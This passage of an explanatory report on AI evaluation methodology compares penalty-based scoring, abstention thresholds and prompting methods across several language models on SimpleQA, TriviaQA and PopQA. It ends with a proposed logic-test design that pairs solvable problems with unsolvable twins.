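2. The same model sees both answers and judges whether they are consistent.
3. If they are, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise it replies "I don't know".

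They ran it on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-4.1 graded the replies. (The notes published with the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5, so it isn't certain which version took the test.)

The table shows each model's results without and then with the consistency check, when the prompt contained no scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from rounded scores, so they could be off by about a point.

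| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

GPT-5's accuracy is 0.49 and its score with L = 1 is 0.05, so its share of wrong answers is 0.49 − 0.05 = 0.44. With the check, that share falls to 0.42 − 0.28 = 0.14. Per 1,000 questions, the check removes 70 correct answers and 300 wrong ones. Of the answers GPT-5 gives, 47% are wrong without the check and 25% are wrong with it. Accuracy alone ranks the less reliable system first, both for GPT-5 and for the other three models.

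A fairly small penalty for wrong answers reverses the ranking. For GPT-5, the check raises the score once the penalty exceeds 70/300, or about 0.23 points per wrong answer. For Gemini, which benefits least per correct answer lost, the threshold is about 0.5 points.

In the other half of the experiment, the prompt included the rule. At t = 75%, for example, it told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below 75%, and that abstaining would earn 75% of the credit for a correct answer. The scores below use the penalty scale.

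| Model | L = 0: alone | L = 0: with second answer | L = 1: alone | L = 1: with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently favour the method, even when errors carry no penalty (L = 0). But abstaining would have been pointless at L = 0, so they replaced the original check with one where the model picked the better of its two answers. The small gains there show that a second attempt helps a model guess, but not that the model could use the original check without losing points.

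At L = 1, the check improves the scores whether or not the prompt mentions the penalty, so subtracting points is enough to reverse the ranking. Stating the rule also lets the models respond to it. Grok 4's score without the check rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the prompt announced the penalty.

The models didn't respond enough to the scoring rule. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so always abstaining would have scored higher. A score is negative exactly when the share of a model's answers that are correct is below the threshold. At the 90% threshold, fewer than 90% of each model's answers were therefore correct, although the models should have answered only when they were at least 90% likely to be right.

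High penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in the answer key. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have such mistakes. At L = 9, marking a correct answer as wrong lowers its score by 10 points, so these mistakes could lower a model's average score by up to 0.3. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* describes a 1,000-question version of the test that corrects faulty labels and removes redundant questions, which makes that version a better choice when penalties are large.

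### Whether models obey a stated threshold

A model may abstain more after reading a scoring rule simply because the rule mentions abstaining, even if the model doesn't follow it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of mentioning abstention from actual rule-following in small open models. The main tests covered 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages of post-training. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA, and the rule used Kalai and colleagues' wording.

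Half the prompts included an extra instruction to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rate on 500 questions.

| Prompt | No rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should also have increased abstention, but it fell by 0.8 points with the line and 5.5 points without it. The limited room to rise when abstention is already at 93% can't fully explain this, because four other models abstained on only 38–66% of questions with the line, and raising the threshold increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

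Moon also checked whether models were consistent on individual questions. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% shouldn't answer it at 75%, unless the new threshold changed its confidence. Without the extra line, the models broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and one model broke it on 40%.

Perhaps the models don't know how likely they are to be right. To test this, Moon supplied the probability. The prompt showed a question with the model's own answer, stated that the answer was, say, 70% likely to be correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. At 70%, the model should give the answer when t = 50% and abstain when t = 90%. On a scale where 0 means that the threshold makes no difference and 1 means that the model follows it perfectly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but on real questions a higher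 threshold raised their abstention by only about 3 points.

The alternative is to leave the threshold t out of the prompt. Moon had the models answer every question, used rescaled P(True) scores to estimate the probability that each answer was correct, and released only the answers whose estimated probability was above t.

| Threshold | Answered, with the extra line | Correct among those | Answered, with outside filter | Correct among those |
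|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The filter clearly scored better at 50%, because the prompted models withheld many answers worth giving. At 75% the difference was too small to show which was better. The filter's performance also depends on its calibration data. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which has more obscure subjects, it scored worse at 75% than abstaining on every question would have.

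Training produced mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to apply thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 17% of questions at 30%, a threshold it hadn't seen, but 31% at the stricter 50%. A copy trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, with 64% answered at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But what both versions had learned was fragile, since adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made them answer more than 90% of questions at 75%.

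These models are small. The four large models in the Nature experiment did abstain more as the threshold rose, but large models still depart from the rule. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, when it should have declined only those it was very unlikely to answer correctly.

### Announced payoffs and a forced guess

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried a fuller prompt in *I-CALM*. It includes a request for a confidence level, a scoring rule (+1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining) and five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p − (1 − p) is greater than 0.4, so the implied threshold is 70%.

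In the second stage of their test, the researchers ask the model for its best guess on each question where it abstained, which shows whether the withheld answer would have been wrong. The "targeting" score in the table is the share of wrong answers that the model withheld minus the share of correct answers that it withheld. The score is 1 if the model withholds all the wrong answers and none of the correct ones. It is 0 if abstention is unrelated to correctness, as when a model abstains on everything.

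| Model | Method | Answered | Wrong among answers | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 97% | 53% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 mini | "Say I don't know if uncertain" | 29% | 22% | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 mini | Cut-off on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 99.9% | 44% | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "Say I don't know if uncertain" | 70% | 33% | 0.31 |
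| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Cut-off on stated confidence | 71% | 33% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 71% | 32% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 96% | 68% | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | "Say I don't know if uncertain" | 0.2% | 12% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | Cut-off on stated confidence | 45% | 57% | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 45% | 52% | 0.49 |

On PopQA, I-CALM greatly reduced wrong answers compared with the plain question, but its advantage over a simple cut-off on stated confidence was uneven. The overall 28.7% improvement in targeting is the average of an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini and gains of 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama. The plain instruction to admit uncertainty made Llama abstain on almost every question, which would not be clear from a low error rate alone.

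With GPT-5 mini, removing the payoffs from the prompt raised the share of questions answered from 56% to 76% and lowered targeting from 0.44 to 0.33. Removing the request for confidence made the model abstain on three quarters of the questions, including many it could have answered correctly.

Zong and colleagues also announced some extreme payoffs to GPT-5 mini. For payoffs a for a correct answer, −b for a wrong one and g for abstaining, the threshold is (g + b)/(a + b), which gives the fourth column below. (The first row differs from the main I-CALM result, apparently because these prompts left out the five principles.)

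| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Implied threshold | Withheld, of wrong answers | Withheld, of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 10% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 6% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 9% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 78% | 32% |

Multiplying the penalty by 100 had almost no effect. In the last row, the reward for abstaining is 40 times the reward for a correct answer, yet the model still gave two thirds of its correct answers, so it clearly wasn't maximising the announced reward. I-CALM is a reasonable way to get more selective answers from a model that nobody can retrain, but a developer has to find rewards and penalties that work by trial and error, because the model doesn't follow them as written.

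### Objections to penalties

People almost never tell a chatbot how much a wrong answer would harm them, and Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated scoring rule are closer to ordinary use. Such tests should therefore continue, with a penalty for wrong answers applied when scoring. Open rubrics, which state the rule, are also useful because they measure whether a company that builds a medical or legal product can make the model more cautious by telling it to be.

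No single penalty suits every wrong answer, because an invented meaning for an acronym does little harm while an invented load limit for a lift could kill someone. If a test's results include the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, readers can apply whatever penalty suits them. This works only when the prompt doesn't state a scoring rule. A stated penalty can change the model's answers, so an open-rubric test, which includes the penalty in the prompt, has to be run at several penalties.

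More troublingly, a program that always abstains beats four leading models at L = 3. The score is right for those stakes, because a user would have been better off with no answers than with the ones those models gave. But nobody would want to use the program, and a test can easily expose it by including L = 0, where it scores 0 and Gemini 3 Pro scores 0.71. Forcing models to guess, as Zong and colleagues do, also identifies models that answer some questions but abstain too often.

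The objection about partial answers is harder to meet. "Probably 1837, but I'd check" is neither a plain answer nor an abstention, and "some time in the 1830s" may be all the user needs. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories are deliberately simple. For short answers, asking the model for its confidence as a percentage and scoring that with the Brier score avoids the problem. Long replies would need much more grading because each claim would have to be scored separately.

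Even short replies can be hard to classify as answers or abstentions. For one of Moon's reasoning models, a grader that read the whole reply counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a program that searched the first sentence for phrases like "I don't know" counted 1%. A published abstention rate means little without the study's method for identifying abstentions.

### A procedure for logic tests

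Most of the ten evaluations, including the mathematics and reasoning tests, contain only questions that have answers. A model can therefore do well on all of these without recognising that a problem can't be solved. A logic test could measure both how well a model solves problems and how well it recognises unsolvable ones, as follows.

**A test can pair each solvable problem with an unsolvable twin.** For example, a solvable problem might have the premises that every parcel from Oslo goes by air, that all air parcels go through a scanner, and that parcel 7 is from Oslo. If the question is whether parcel 7 went through a scanner, the answer is yes. The twin asks the same question but replaces the last premise with "parcel 9 is from Oslo". Replacing the premise is better than deleting it because the two versions stay the same length. A theorem prover should confirm that the twin's premises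 entail neither the statement that parcel 7 went through a scanner nor its negation.

**Allow "cannot be determined", and keep it separate from "I couldn't work it out".** Only the second is an abstention, since the first is a claim about the premises and can be false. With a penalty of L, the scores are:

| Reply | Solvable problem (answer: yes) | Unsolvable twin |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 1 | −L |
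| "No" | −L | −L |
| "Cannot be determined" | −L | 1 |
| "I couldn't work it out" | 0 | 0 |

A program that always replies "cannot be determined" gets every unsolvable twin right and every solvable problem wrong. Its average score is (1 − L)/2, which is 0 at L = 1 and −1 at L = 3. The test should also report the number of pairs in which the model got both versions right. That number is zero for any program that always gives the same reply.

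Scoring should check the reason as well as the label, because models in PROLONG often gave the right verdict for a false reason. On a solvable problem, the model can list the premises it used, and a prover can check that the conclusion follows from those alone. On a twin, the model can name a missing fact that would settle the question. Several facts may qualify, such as "parcel 7 is from Oslo" or "parcel 7 went by air". The checker should accept any fact that is missing from the prompt, is consistent with the premises and settles the question, except the conclusion itself or its negation.

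**Evaluations should report results by proof depth and by rarity.** Depth should vary while prompt length stays fixed. To vary rarity, the test can leave out one real-world premise that the model must supply from memory, such as which country a town is in, and use both famous and obscure towns. The instructions must then say that general knowledge is allowed, and each problem's unanswerable twin must lack something that general knowledge could not supply. Running the same problems with the premise written out shows whether errors came from memory or from inference. If accuracy on obscure towns recovers, the model could do the logic but lacked the fact.

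Three depths and three levels of rarity make nine groups. With 100 pairs of problems in each, the test needs 1,800 problems, and a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. That is precise enough to detect a collapse at high depth but not to rank two similar models.

Testers should report how often a model abstains on solvable problems, counting "I couldn't work it out" separately from false claims that the answer cannot be determined. After each abstention, the tester can ask for a best guess. If most of these guesses are right, and their accuracy is well above chance, the model is abstaining too often.

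The whole test should run first without a stated penalty and then with several different penalties. Some prompts should be repeated unchanged to measure how much the answers vary by chance. A prover can do most of the grading, so the main expense is generating the model's reasoning. None of the deduction benchmarks described earlier combines all these features, though most of the features appear in at least one of them.
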